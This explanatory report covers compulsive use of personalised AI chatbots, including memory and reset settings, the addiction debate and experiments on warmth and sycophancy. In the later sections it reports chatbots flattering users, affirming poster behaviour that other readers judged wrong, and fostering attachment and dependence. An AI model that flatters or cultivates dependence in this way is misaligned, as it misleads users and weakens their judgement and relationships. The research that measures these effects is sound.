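# Compulsive use of personalised AI chatbots, and whether users can reset or escape their influence

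## What is a personalised chatbot, and what can be reset?

A personalised chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language and adapts its replies to the person using it. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Meta AI are general-purpose examples, while Replika is a more specialised product that its maker markets as a companion. Early versions of these products started each conversation with no information from previous ones. Most now have memory, which keeps information about a user between conversations as saved facts, summaries or searchable past chats. Some people find these products hard to stop using, and researchers worry that a system which adapts to people may also change them. The large products all let users delete at least part of what they store, but whether this undoes the chatbot's influence depends on what the deletion removes.

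Personalisation means adapting a system's output to one user, using information the system holds or infers about them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), which reports a five-day trial that Google DeepMind ran with 992 people, uses much the same definition. Inference matters because a user who writes about a crying baby at three in the morning is probably a parent, even if she doesn't say so. Recommender systems and targeted advertising personalised their output this way long before chatbots did. Personalisation is persuasive when it changes what a user believes, wants or does, whether or not anyone intended the change.

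### Where information about the user gets in

Suppose a user named Maya types, "Tom's party is on Saturday. Should I go?" The language model that answers her turns text into more text and retains nothing about her afterwards. To make up for this, the app around the model assembles one long document before each reply, with Maya's question at the end, and the model computes an answer from the whole document. Akbulut and colleagues explain that the tailoring happens when the model is used, not when it is trained.

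The current conversation is part of that document. If Maya complained of exhaustion ten minutes ago, the chatbot's reply can reflect that. A new chat starts without the complaint unless a memory feature has saved it.

The chatbot also receives the custom instructions she wrote months ago, which tell it to be brief and blunt. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* distinguishes this direct guidance from details that build up across conversations.

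Saved facts are short entries such as "vegetarian" or "has an old friend called Tom". Maya can ask the chatbot to save one, but she rarely needs to. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of memory in five commercial products, cites earlier research on ChatGPT in which users had initiated only 4% of the stored entries and 28% contained personal information. Claude saves entries under topic headings during a conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

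Summaries of past chats carry more information, and what they include is less predictable. In the DeepMind trial, participants talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. For one group, the researchers generated a running summary of all sessions so far at the end of each day and placed it in the next day's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's words. For another group, Gemini 3.1 Pro instead turned questionnaire answers into a short written portrait, in which a score of 4 out of 5 became "often stays on task". In both groups, the personalisation consisted of inserted text.

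Commercial systems are more elaborate. *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a ChatGPT feature named "dreaming", which revises stored memories over time so that they stay relevant. Old material can still appear in the wrong context. *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time* (Android Authority, 2026) gives a first-hand example of a pretend investment exercise with a chatbot. Almost six months later, when the user was planning real investments, the chatbot reported how much one of the pretend stocks had gained.

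Connected apps give the chatbot information that Maya never typed into it, such as Tom's invitation in her email or a Monday deadline in her calendar. Microsoft uses activity in Bing, Edge and MSN to personalise Copilot, and Copilot chats to personalise those products. Meta uses age, gender and interests that it derives from a person's activity across its services.

The remaining entry point is the model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns one text into another. Users affect these only collectively. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the guidance published with it, human reviewers read a subset of chats, judge the responses and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts for the same purpose when the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on.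 If Maya gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up, her feedback at most slightly changes the model that everybody uses, and does not create a private one that flatters her.

Everything from the current conversation to the connected apps is therefore specific to Maya, while all users share the weights. A model's general warmth and agreeableness come mainly from the shared weights, as do sycophancy (a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice) and relationship-seeking (behaviour that invites a personal bond, such as professions of feeling, self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user). A new user with an empty account can encounter all of these on the first evening, and no personal reset removes them. Maya's instruction to be blunt may make the chatbot less warm, but that instruction is part of her personalisation, so the default warmth returns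 if she clears everything.

Companies could personalise a chatbot by tuning separate weights for each customer. Akbulut and colleagues cite research in which users preferred models fine-tuned on user preference data to models that only received user information in the prompt. Separate weights would make resetting much harder, because removing information from weights requires retraining or direct editing, while removing a saved fact only requires deleting an entry.

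### From engagement to values

Maya talks to her chatbot for forty minutes most evenings. The amount and frequency of her use is called engagement, and it is neither good nor bad by itself. She also opens the app without deciding to whenever she sits down on the train. This is a habit, an action triggered by a familiar cue. Use is compulsive when a person tries and fails to limit it and it harms the rest of their life. Maya's use would be compulsive if she kept resolving to stop at midnight, kept failing, and kept arriving late for work. Forty minutes an evening would not make it compulsive, nor would four hours if she were content and nothing else suffered. Researchers also call compulsive use "problematic use", and they disagree about whether it is a clinical addiction.

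Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an activity gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. Wanting can increase even as liking declines, so Maya may find the conversations duller than she did in spring and still open the app more often. A survey that measures only how much people enjoy a chatbot will not detect this pattern.

Her attitudes, preferences and values can change too. An attitude is a view on one matter, such as that Tom was rude to cancel lunch last month. A preference is a ranking of options, such as wanting to stay in and talk to the chatbot on Saturday more than she wants to go to the party. A value is a general standard for ranking many options, such as the conviction that independence matters more than keeping old friends. If the chatbot sides with her about the lunch, her attitude to Tom may harden within minutes. Showing that her values had changed would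 take much more evidence, from many choices unrelated to Tom. Attitudes are the easiest of the three to measure, because one question before a conversation and one after are enough, but a finding about attitudes should not be treated as a finding about values.

### Three meanings of "reset"

Suppose that after a year Maya wants to undo all this. She might mean deleting the record. A system reset deletes or switches off what the system holds about a user. For Maya, it would remove the note about Tom, the summary of her evenings and the link to her email.

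Maya might instead want to undo the chatbot's effects on her. User reversal is the return of a user's habits, attitudes or preferences to what they would have been without the system. This is a stricter standard than a return to how she was a year ago, because people change anyway. Maya might have drifted away from Tom even without the chatbot. Nobody can observe how she would have been without it, so researchers need a comparison group of similar people who never used one, to see whether the two groups converge.

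Or she might want her surroundings back as they were. Over the year she has followed accounts the chatbot recommended, left a running club, and stopped answering Tom's messages. She can clear the chatbot's memory in a minute, but that won't undo any of these changes. Even if she came to enjoy parties as much as she used to, Tom may have stopped inviting her.

These can happen separately. Maya could lose all interest in the chatbot while a company's servers still hold her complete profile, or she could delete the profile and still open the app the next morning out of habit. They also affect each other. If a cleared system has access to the same mailbox and the user tells it the same stories, much of the record can soon be rebuilt.

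### Percentage points and standard deviations

Studies of reversal report their results in two main units. One is percentage points, the difference between two percentages. If 40% of people in a comparison group would skip the party, and 46% of people who consulted a chatbot would, the effect is 6 percentage points, or six more people in every hundred. The same effect is a 15% relative increase, which sounds more impressive.

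Loneliness, closeness and similar outcomes have no natural unit, only scores on a questionnaire. Researchers therefore divide the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around the average:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation

If loneliness scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a d of 0.30 is a difference of 3 points between the group averages. If the scores also follow a bell curve, a random person from the higher group scores above a random person from the lower group about 58% of the time. That is a modest shift for any individual, but it adds up across hundreds of millions of users. Akbulut and colleagues chose 0.30 as the smallest effect their trial should reliably detect, and calculated that they needed 380 people per group for at least a 90% chance of detecting it. A trial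 of that size can easily miss an effect of 0.10, so a null result does not establish that personalisation has no effect.

Persistence is the share of an effect that remains when researchers measure people again later. If a 6-point gap shrinks to 3 points after a month, persistence is 50%. Reversal is complete when persistence reaches zero.

### Memory settings in late 2026

Users can clear the record through a menu. Most people start with memory on. Jarin and colleagues report that ChatGPT, Replika, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and xAI's Grok enable it by default, while the chatbot from the French company Mistral does not. Google confirms the default for Gemini in *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. Details vary by plan and region.

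| Chatbot | Company | Default | What else it can draw on | How a user clears the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | On | Past chats, custom instructions, files, connected apps | Delete memories, then chats, files and app connections separately |
| Claude | Anthropic | On for Free, Pro and Max plans; off for Team and Enterprise | Searches of past chats on paid plans | Choose "Reset memory"; past chats are separate |
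| Gemini | Google | On | Saved instructions; connected apps | Delete the relevant chats, or all activity; remove instructions and apps separately |
| Copilot | Microsoft | On | Activity in Bing, Edge and MSN | Choose "Delete all memories"; chat history is separate |
| Meta AI | Meta | Saves some details automatically | Profile and activity across Meta's products | Delete saved details in settings, or ask the chatbot to forget them |

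Turning off a chatbot's memory often doesn't delete what it has stored. When a user turns off ChatGPT's memory, the past chats stay, and OpenAI may create new memories from them if the user turns the feature on again. Microsoft keeps Copilot's saved memories until the user deletes them separately. Anthropic shows users two options, "Pause", which keeps the memories but leaves them unused, and "Reset", which erases them permanently. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for office software, turning off personalisation from chat history deletes what the system inferred, but Microsoft restores the deleted memories if the user turns it back on within 30 days.

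The effect of deleting a chat varies by product. In Gemini, it is how users stop the system from using what the chat contained. In Claude, memories that came from the chat remain. In ChatGPT, a saved memory can remain after its chat is deleted, so OpenAI tells users to delete both. When a connected app is also involved, Google tells users to disconnect it as well as delete the relevant chats, because either source alone can supply the same fact again.

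Users don't always see the full record of what a chatbot remembers. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's memory summary as a high-level view that may leave things out, and its "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT mention a fact less often without deleting the source. Companies also handle sensitive information differently, which matters most to people who confide in a chatbot. Anthropic leaves health, religion, politics and similar topics out of Claude's memory unless the user opts in, whereas Google may use sensitive details from past chats whenever Gemini's memory is on.

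Users can keep a single conversation out of memory by using a temporary or incognito chat. ChatGPT's version has an "Unpersonalized" option that also ignores existing memories and custom instructions, though OpenAI may still use limited context in rare, high-risk safety situations. Maya could ask her question about the party there and again in an ordinary chat, then compare the answers to get a rough idea of what her own record contributes. The warmth the model shows all users would be present in both.

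Some copies of a user's data remain after the user deletes it. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. Jarin and colleagues could still extract some deleted details from all five products they audited.

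## Is compulsive chatbot use an addiction?

Even if Maya's late-night use has become compulsive, it is hard to say whether she has an addiction, because neither of the two main diagnostic manuals lists a disorder involving chatbots. According to *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026), the manuals do recognise some behavioural addictions, which are addictions to an activity rather than a substance. The American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR recognises gambling disorder and lists internet gaming disorder as a condition that needs more research. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 recognises both gambling disorder and gaming disorder.

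Gaming is the closest of these to chatting with a program, so the criteria for gaming disorder suggest what a clinician would look for. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe the ICD-11 criteria and a DSM proposal in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*. Under ICD-11, people with gaming disorder have impaired control over their gaming, give it increasing priority over other interests and daily activities, and continue despite negative consequences, typically for a year. The DSM proposal requires at least five of nine signs within a year, including preoccupation, withdrawal symptoms, deceiving others about the amount of play, and functional loss. Neither specifies a number of hours.

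Researchers who study chatbots often work instead from six components of behavioural addiction that the psychologist Mark Griffiths identified:

- Salience: the activity dominates the person's thoughts and behaviour.
- Mood modification: the person uses it to change how they feel.
- Tolerance: they need more of it to get the same effect.
- Withdrawal: they feel bad when they cut down or stop.
- Conflict: it interferes with the rest of their life.
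- Relapse: they try to cut down and fail.

Some of these also describe a teenager who has just discovered the guitar, thinks about little else and feels better for playing. Loss of control and harm distinguish a disorder from an enthusiasm. Vasiliu's provisional criteria for problematic chatbot use are failed attempts to cut down, damage to study, work or social life, reliance on the chatbot to manage emotions, and continued use despite knowing the consequences. Vasiliu reserves "addiction" for a more severe and persistent pattern that also includes tolerance and withdrawal.

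### What users describe on Reddit

The most detailed accounts of compulsive use come from people who posted about it unprompted. Shen and colleagues searched Reddit for discussions of chatbot addiction between ChatGPT's release and April 2025, and narrowed the results by hand to 794 posts and comments. Three coders then kept the 334 entries, from 14 forums, in which users described their own problem. One user said they opened the chatbots every time they tried to pick up an old hobby, and reinstalled the app whenever they deleted it. They said doing anything else made their chest hurt, and only chatting relieved the stress.

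Shen and colleagues explain the pull of chatbots with what they call the "AI Genie", meaning that users can get exactly what they want, on almost any subject, by typing a request. A fan fiction reader has to find a story she likes, whereas a chatbot user can ask for one and then change the ending. Much of this tailoring happens within the current conversation, so it doesn't require the chatbot to remember its users. But every user can get this tailoring, so it can't by itself explain why only some lose control of their use.

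The researchers sorted the entries into three types by what the person used the chatbot for. The largest, with 125 entries, was escapist roleplay, in which people become absorbed in stories and characters they create with the chatbot and often prefer them to their own lives. One user spent entire days entering prompts and reading about the characters, neglecting schoolwork. In 22 entries, the writer had a history of maladaptive daydreaming (fantasising so much that it interferes with daily life), and one of these writers said the chatbot had made it far more intense.

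Another 86 entries described a pseudosocial companion, a chatbot that the user treats as a partner, friend or relative. Loneliness was a common background for these users. Among entries that mentioned a symptom, 36% of those in the companion group reported trouble managing emotions, compared with 17% of those in the roleplay group.

The researchers named the last type the epistemic rabbit hole. These users ask question after question and persuade themselves they are being productive. One reported headaches and brain fog that years of gaming and web surfing had never caused. Only 13 entries fit this type, too few to say much about it. The remaining 110 entries were not assigned a type. The researchers also found 23 entries about compulsive sexual use, but treated this as something that can occur within any type.

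Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) studied a younger group in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*. They examined 318 posts from the Reddit forum for Character.AI, a service on which people talk to fictional characters, celebrities and characters they create. All the writers gave their age as 13 to 17. The service accepted users from 13 at the time, and began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. About a quarter of the posts described using Character.AI for emotional support, far more than mentioned creativity or entertainment.

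The teenagers reported lost sleep, falling grades and neglected friends. One used to skip classes to chat, and another logged 89 hours of screen time in a week. Namvarpour and colleagues write of "overreliance" and avoid calling the teenagers addicts, but they coded the posts against Griffiths' six components of addiction. The other team used the same components for most of its symptoms.

| Component | Shen and colleagues: share of the 197 entries that mentioned a symptom | Namvarpour and colleagues: most common matching theme, as a share of 318 posts |
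|---|---|---|
| Salience | 55% | Feeling attached to the bots, 13.5% |
| Mood modification | 14% | Using the site to improve mood, 4.1% |
| Tolerance | Not among the listed symptoms | Use that began innocently and grew, 4.1% |
| Withdrawal | 19% | Upset at changes to the site, 6.9% |
| Conflict | 32% | Frustration with their own use, 18.9% |
| Relapse | 23% | Quitting and coming back, 4.7% |

Drexel University's announcement, *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots*, presents the posts as evidence of all six components, but some of the posts match the components only loosely. Most of the "withdrawal" was distress or annoyance after Character.AI had removed features or characters, which customers of any service might feel. Only five posts described lingering thoughts about the bots after quitting. Most of the "tolerance" was casual use that had become serious, which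 is how most hobbies develop. Only five posts described the kind of increase in use that Griffiths' definition requires.

The evidence of conflict is much stronger. In 60 posts, teenagers were frustrated that they couldn't stop, and in 40 they said they put the site ahead of everything else. Clinicians look for such failures of control and such harm, although nobody examined the teenagers or verified what they wrote.

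### Why the posts cannot show how common the problem is

Namvarpour and colleagues found their 318 posts by searching the forum for terms such as "addict", "obsess" and "can't live without". Teenagers who used Character.AI happily for an hour a week had little reason to write a post containing such terms, so the search would probably have missed them. The posts therefore can't be used to estimate how common the problem was among the forum's more than 2.5 million members. It could have affected one in a hundred or one in five.

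The percentages from the posts reflect only what the writers chose to mention. A relapse was described in 4.7% of the posts, but other writers may have relapsed without saying so, since nobody asked them. Shen and colleagues' figures have the same limitation, and they also leave out the 137 entries that mentioned no symptom. Including those entries lowers the share that mentioned salience from 55% to 33%.

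Collecting more posts doesn't solve this. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) gathered 2,428 posts and found that difficulty with self-regulation was the most common theme, as one would expect when one of its two forums was called r/ChatbotAddiction. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), a follow-up to the Drexel study, narrowed 895,600 posts from 260 communities to 3,930, again selecting for attachment and overuse. This time a language model estimated whether each writer was a teenager, but nobody verified the writers' ages.

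Posts like these are good evidence that the experience exists and show what forms it takes. Estimating how common it is requires a sample of users chosen without regard to whether they have a problem.

### The case against the label

Some addiction researchers think "addiction" is the wrong word. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, place "ChatGPT addiction" in a long series of alarms about new technology, which tend to arise when people suddenly adopt something that changes their daily routines. When they wrote, there were already at least four scales for measuring ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on criteria for substance use disorders. In their view, researchers had described an intensive habit in the vocabulary of drug addiction and then treated the resemblance as a finding.

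They say that researchers need convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment before calling a behaviour addictive, and that studies of chatbots had not provided it. They also think that using the label too early is harmful because people may receive treatment they don't need and governments may over-regulate tools that have many benefits.

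Shen and colleagues present the Reddit entries they studied partly as an answer to this critique, since the writers describe failed attempts to stop and real damage to their lives. The entries make it hard to claim that nobody is harmed, but they are only a partial answer because they can't show whether the chatbot caused the harm. For example, a depressed student who spends all night on Character.AI might otherwise have spent the night watching television.

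A more recent review reaches a similar conclusion. Onour Impram of Marmara University and Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University led a critical narrative review, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. Dolan (2026) reported on it for the news site PsyPost on 2 December, in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*. The reviewers found that people form personally meaningful connections with these systems, but that the studies establish neither true attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction. They describe a wide range of involvement, with no single path from warm feelings to clinical disorder.

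The reviewers also argue that "attachment" has a stricter meaning in psychology than in conversation. An attached person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, uses them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffers when separated from them. Maya may open the app whenever she is upset, which fits one of these descriptions, but a study that records only this, or only how fond she is of the chatbot, does not test the others. Relying on a chatbot for reassurance is not in itself a disorder. The reviewers reserve "problematic use" for people who lose control of their use, let it crowd out other priorities, or continue despite real harm.

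The review's evidence base is thin, as Dolan's account makes clear. The records of the original literature search no longer existed, so the team rebuilt its set of studies by checking each one against published records, and it does not claim that the set is complete. The review covers work up to 2025, before both Reddit studies appeared at an April 2026 conference. It supports the conclusion that nobody has demonstrated a chatbot addiction, but not the stronger conclusion that none exists.

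### What the questionnaires count

Surveys could in principle settle whether compulsive chatbot use is an addiction, because researchers can put the same questions to contented and unhappy users, but the questions themselves are a problem. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that researchers use "dependence", "addiction", "overreliance" and "compulsive use" inconsistently, and often interchangeably. Researchers adapted many of the questionnaires from scales for addiction to social media, smartphones and computers, and one study borrowed seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction.

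Replacing "my smartphone" with "ChatGPT" in a questionnaire item can change what the item measures. Dagnino and colleagues give the example of a scale that includes "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information". The first item is about control and the second is about emotional attachment. Someone who simply finds ChatGPT useful could agree with the third, which would raise their dependence score. Another scale has a component for trust in what the model writes, which the reviewers regard as a measure of harmless reliance.

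Mismatches like this were common. Sixteen of the 37 studies were meant to examine behavioural addiction or compulsive use, but the reviewers judged that only seven of them used questions that measured it. Vasiliu also points out that it is circular to build a questionnaire from the symptoms of smartphone addiction and then treat high scores as evidence that chatbot addiction is a condition in its own right.

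Xing Zhang and colleagues surveyed more than 1,000 adults. *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction* (Iyer, 2025) reports that their scores for chatbot dependence had only a weak association with depression and no significant association with overall mental well-being. Among people who used chatbots mainly to look things up, higher dependence scores were associated with better outcomes. It would be strange to call that an addiction, and the most likely explanation is that the scale partly measures how useful people find the product.

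Social media research has had the same difficulty for longer. Maurage, Maurage and colleagues (2026), in *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior*, found that the items on a scale of addictive social media use fall into two groups, core and peripheral. Scores on the core items were weakly linked to psychological problems, sleep problems and life satisfaction, while scores on the peripheral items had almost no link to them. Adding both groups into a single total can give an enthusiastic user and a distressed one the same score.

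### How many people are affected?

These problems affect every available figure. The largest study that Vasiliu cites surveyed 5,057 Chinese adolescents and classed 17.14% of them as dependent on AI. A semester later, it classed 24.19% of the 3,843 who took the second survey as dependent. The researchers used five questions adapted from measures of smartphone addiction, so the figures show how many pupils passed a threshold on that questionnaire. About 1,200 pupils dropped out between the surveys, and some of the increase may have occurred because dependent pupils were more likely to stay.

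Vasiliu also cites a survey of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe, in which 32.7% showed addictive patterns. The survey did cover clinically relevant behaviour, including failed attempts to cut down and continued use despite academic harm. However, the sample was small, and students have unusually strong practical reasons to use a chatbot every day. College or university students also made up the samples in 20 of the 37 studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed.

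*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites the highest figure, from a survey of 1,000 chatbot users in which 76% had questionnaire scores indicating "light to moderate dependence". A category that includes three quarters of the users surveyed probably describes ordinary reliance on a convenient tool.

Drexel University estimates that more than half of US teenagers regularly use companion chatbots. A teenager can chat regularly without losing control or coming to harm, so the estimate shows how many are exposed but not how many struggle to stop.

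Vasiliu gives no nationally representative estimate and says consistent epidemiological studies are scarce. The published figures range from 17% to 76%, mainly because the studies measured different things in different groups. Nobody yet knows what share of chatbot users have lost control of their use and been harmed by it.

### What depends on the word

A recognised diagnosis would help people seeking treatment by giving clinicians an agreed condition to treat and making treatments easier to test. Vasiliu found no evidence-based treatment for problematic chatbot use, only suggestions, such as cognitive behavioural therapy, borrowed from the treatment of other internet problems. Companies are selling treatment anyway. UKAT's *What Is AI Addiction?*, for example, advertises a rehabilitation provider's programmes to people whose relationship with AI feels unmanageable, and lists the "AIholic"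 critique among its references.

Clinicians can also help with problems such as lost sleep and distress without first deciding whether the person is addicted. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who had created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all based on his idol. He spent about two hours a day with them, and his sleep and work suffered. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced them with two characters resembling caring sisters and excluded romantic themes, and he gradually improved over the next ten days. This is one case with no comparison, so he might have improved anyway.

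The word "addiction" also matters in disputes over liability. Zhu and colleagues note that wrongful-death lawsuits have led courts to examine whether chatbot output is protected speech or a regulated product. Someone suing over compulsive use would have reason to call it an addiction, since the term suggests that the product overpowered the user's judgement. The company could reply that no diagnostic manual lists the disorder and that the user was lonely or depressed beforehand.

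The same symptom can be used to argue for or against calling compulsive use an addiction. When a service disappears and its users grieve, a researcher working from the six components may record their grief as withdrawal. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* suggests that distress after a sudden loss of support may instead be an expected response and a matter of consumer protection, in which case the company may have treated its customers badly.

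Both disputes rest on the question of whether the user or the product causes compulsive use. The study of Chinese adolescents gives some support to the view that the cause lies in the user, because it found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but not the reverse. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), the university's announcement of the Shen study, suggests that chatbot design could be partly to blame. These explanations are compatible, because loneliness may determine who is at risk while design determines how strongly the chatbot attracts them. Reddit posts can't separate the two, since they contain only users' own theories of what hooked them. Separating them requires experiments in which researchers change the chatbot and measure how people behave.

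## What keeps people coming back to a chatbot?

Since 2025, several teams have experimentally changed a chatbot's behaviour, or how much people use it, and then followed the users for weeks. Many of these researchers suspect that the problem starts in training. A model that learns to please people in one short conversation may please them less after a month, and may never do them much good.

### Training on a first impression

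A language model trained only to predict text can continue any document but has no consistent manner. Companies give it one using people's judgements, such as which of two replies to the same message is better, or a user's thumbs-up. A second model learns from many such judgements to predict which replies people will favour. The company then adjusts the chatbot's weights so that its replies score higher on the second model, and repeats the process.

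Suppose a user tells her chatbot that she has stopped answering a friend's messages. One possible reply praises her for protecting her peace, and another asks whether the friend might be worried. If most people who compare the two prefer the praise, training on their choices makes praise more likely for every user. They choose within a minute or so, but a friendship takes months to lapse, and by then nobody is collecting ratings. Asking for ratings too early can therefore make a chatbot flattering even if the company doesn't want that.

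*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this explains why current models are so sociable and agreeable. The argument depends on people approving of agreement even when it serves them badly, and there is now good evidence that they do.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Other readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but eleven leading models of the GPT-4o generation affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average.

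The researchers then asked 800 people to recall a real conflict from their lives and discuss it, over eight turns, with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the endorsing version felt about one point more "in the right" and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions.

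Judgements shifted more in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute. When participants wrote to the other party, 50% of those who had received the endorsing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Neither a warm, humanlike tone nor being told that the reply came from an AI made a significant difference to people's judgements, so the shifts seem to have come from the endorsement itself.

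Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because readers often took "neutral" replies as tacit agreement. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the effect of criticism rather than flattery. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, addressed this by having the model remove validating language from its replies in a second pass. They gave 500 people short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabelled and in random order, and asked which one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

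Neither team trained a model on these preferences, so the last step in the argument is still an inference. But a company that did train on them would be rewarding agreement.

### How liking and wanting separate

A single conversation can't show whether a chatbot's appeal lasts. Liking and wanting usually rise and fall together, since people seek out what they enjoy. But with repetition, pleasure tends to fade, while the urge to repeat the experience can survive or grow, especially when a familiar cue sets it off. In severe drug addiction, people pursue a substance they no longer much enjoy. In milder cases, the activity only takes time away from sleep, exercise or friends.

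Kirk and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, designed a trial to look for this separation. They needed chatbots that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user and in as little else as possible. They started with Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta with downloadable weights. As such a model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers looked for one further list, called a steering vector, that would change the model's manner when they added it at a particular layer:

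steered numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector

To find the vector, the researchers used nearly 16,000 training examples, each pairing a reply that tried to form a bond with the user with one that kept its distance. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the bonding replies more probable and subtracting it made the distant ones more probable. The multiplier λ sets how much of the vector is added or subtracted. At +1 the model is at its warmest, expressing emotions and claiming lived experience. At −1 it is cold and formal, and at 0 it behaves as Meta released it.

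Instructing a model to "be warm" would have been simpler than steering it, but users can talk a model out of an instruction. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, prompted models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

Raising λ from −1.5 to +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used, also increased scores on a test of sycophancy from 37% to 89%. The warm chatbots were therefore probably more agreeable too, so it's unclear from the trial how much of their pull came from warmth and how much from agreement.

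The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. They talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five settings of λ and to either personal and emotional topics or debates about UK policy. They also varied whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who began the conversations, 91% reached the final day. A separate study gave 1,506 other people a single session and surveyed them again about a month later.

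The table compares people who had the two warm settings with people who had the two cold ones. All scales run from 0 to 100 except the two health measures, which are in standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome in the trial by Kirk and colleagues | Warm minus cold | Course over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Gap fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) | Gap stayed flat |
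| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warm chatbots |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warm chatbots |
| Relying on it for problems or advice | +2.7 | No clear change in the gap |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared once, at the end |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD | Compared once, at the end |
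| Social health | +0.04 SD (no clear difference) | Compared once, at the end |

The clearest result is that people's liking for the warm chatbots faded. Ratings of the warm chatbots as engaging fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. At those rates, the gap would narrow by about 7 points between the first session and the twentieth, which matches the observed change. A developer who tested both versions on the first day would have seen nearly three times the advantage that remained on the twentieth. People still found the warm chatbots more engaging at the end.

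Wanting, by contrast, appeared to increase. Kirk and colleagues measured "separation distress" by asking people each Friday how far they agreed that they were sad the week's conversations were over. The average rose by 1.9 points a week across all groups, while feeling understood fell by 1.7 points a week. They acknowledge that long human relationships can also lose their early excitement while attachment deepens, but in that case feeling understood should hold steady or grow.

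In the long trial, people who had used a warm chatbot were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The single-session study found no such effect a month later, which the researchers take as a sign that repeated use creates the demand. But participants in the long trial answered straight after their final conversation, while those in the single-session study answered a month after theirs. A warm chatbot might raise people's interest for only a few days, however often they use it.

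At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them the chance to say goodbye, which took extra time for no extra pay. In the long trial, 44% accepted. Averaged across settings, people with warm chatbots were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. This was the trial's only behavioural test of attachment, and its results were less clear than those from the questionnaires.

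Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked when the chatbot's warmth was set to λ = +0.5, and were lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at a robot that looks almost human. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and estimated that the median 2025 model corresponded to λ = 0.28. This means ordinary commercial chatbots were already closer to the most attractive setting than to the neutral one.

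None of this improved people's health. The 95% range for the effect of warmth on emotional health ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a tiny average benefit or harm. Warm chatbots lifted people's mood right after a conversation by 2.5 points more than cold ones, but the lift shrank over the month. People who discussed their feelings every day finished with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who debated policy.

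### From an odds ratio to one person in 23

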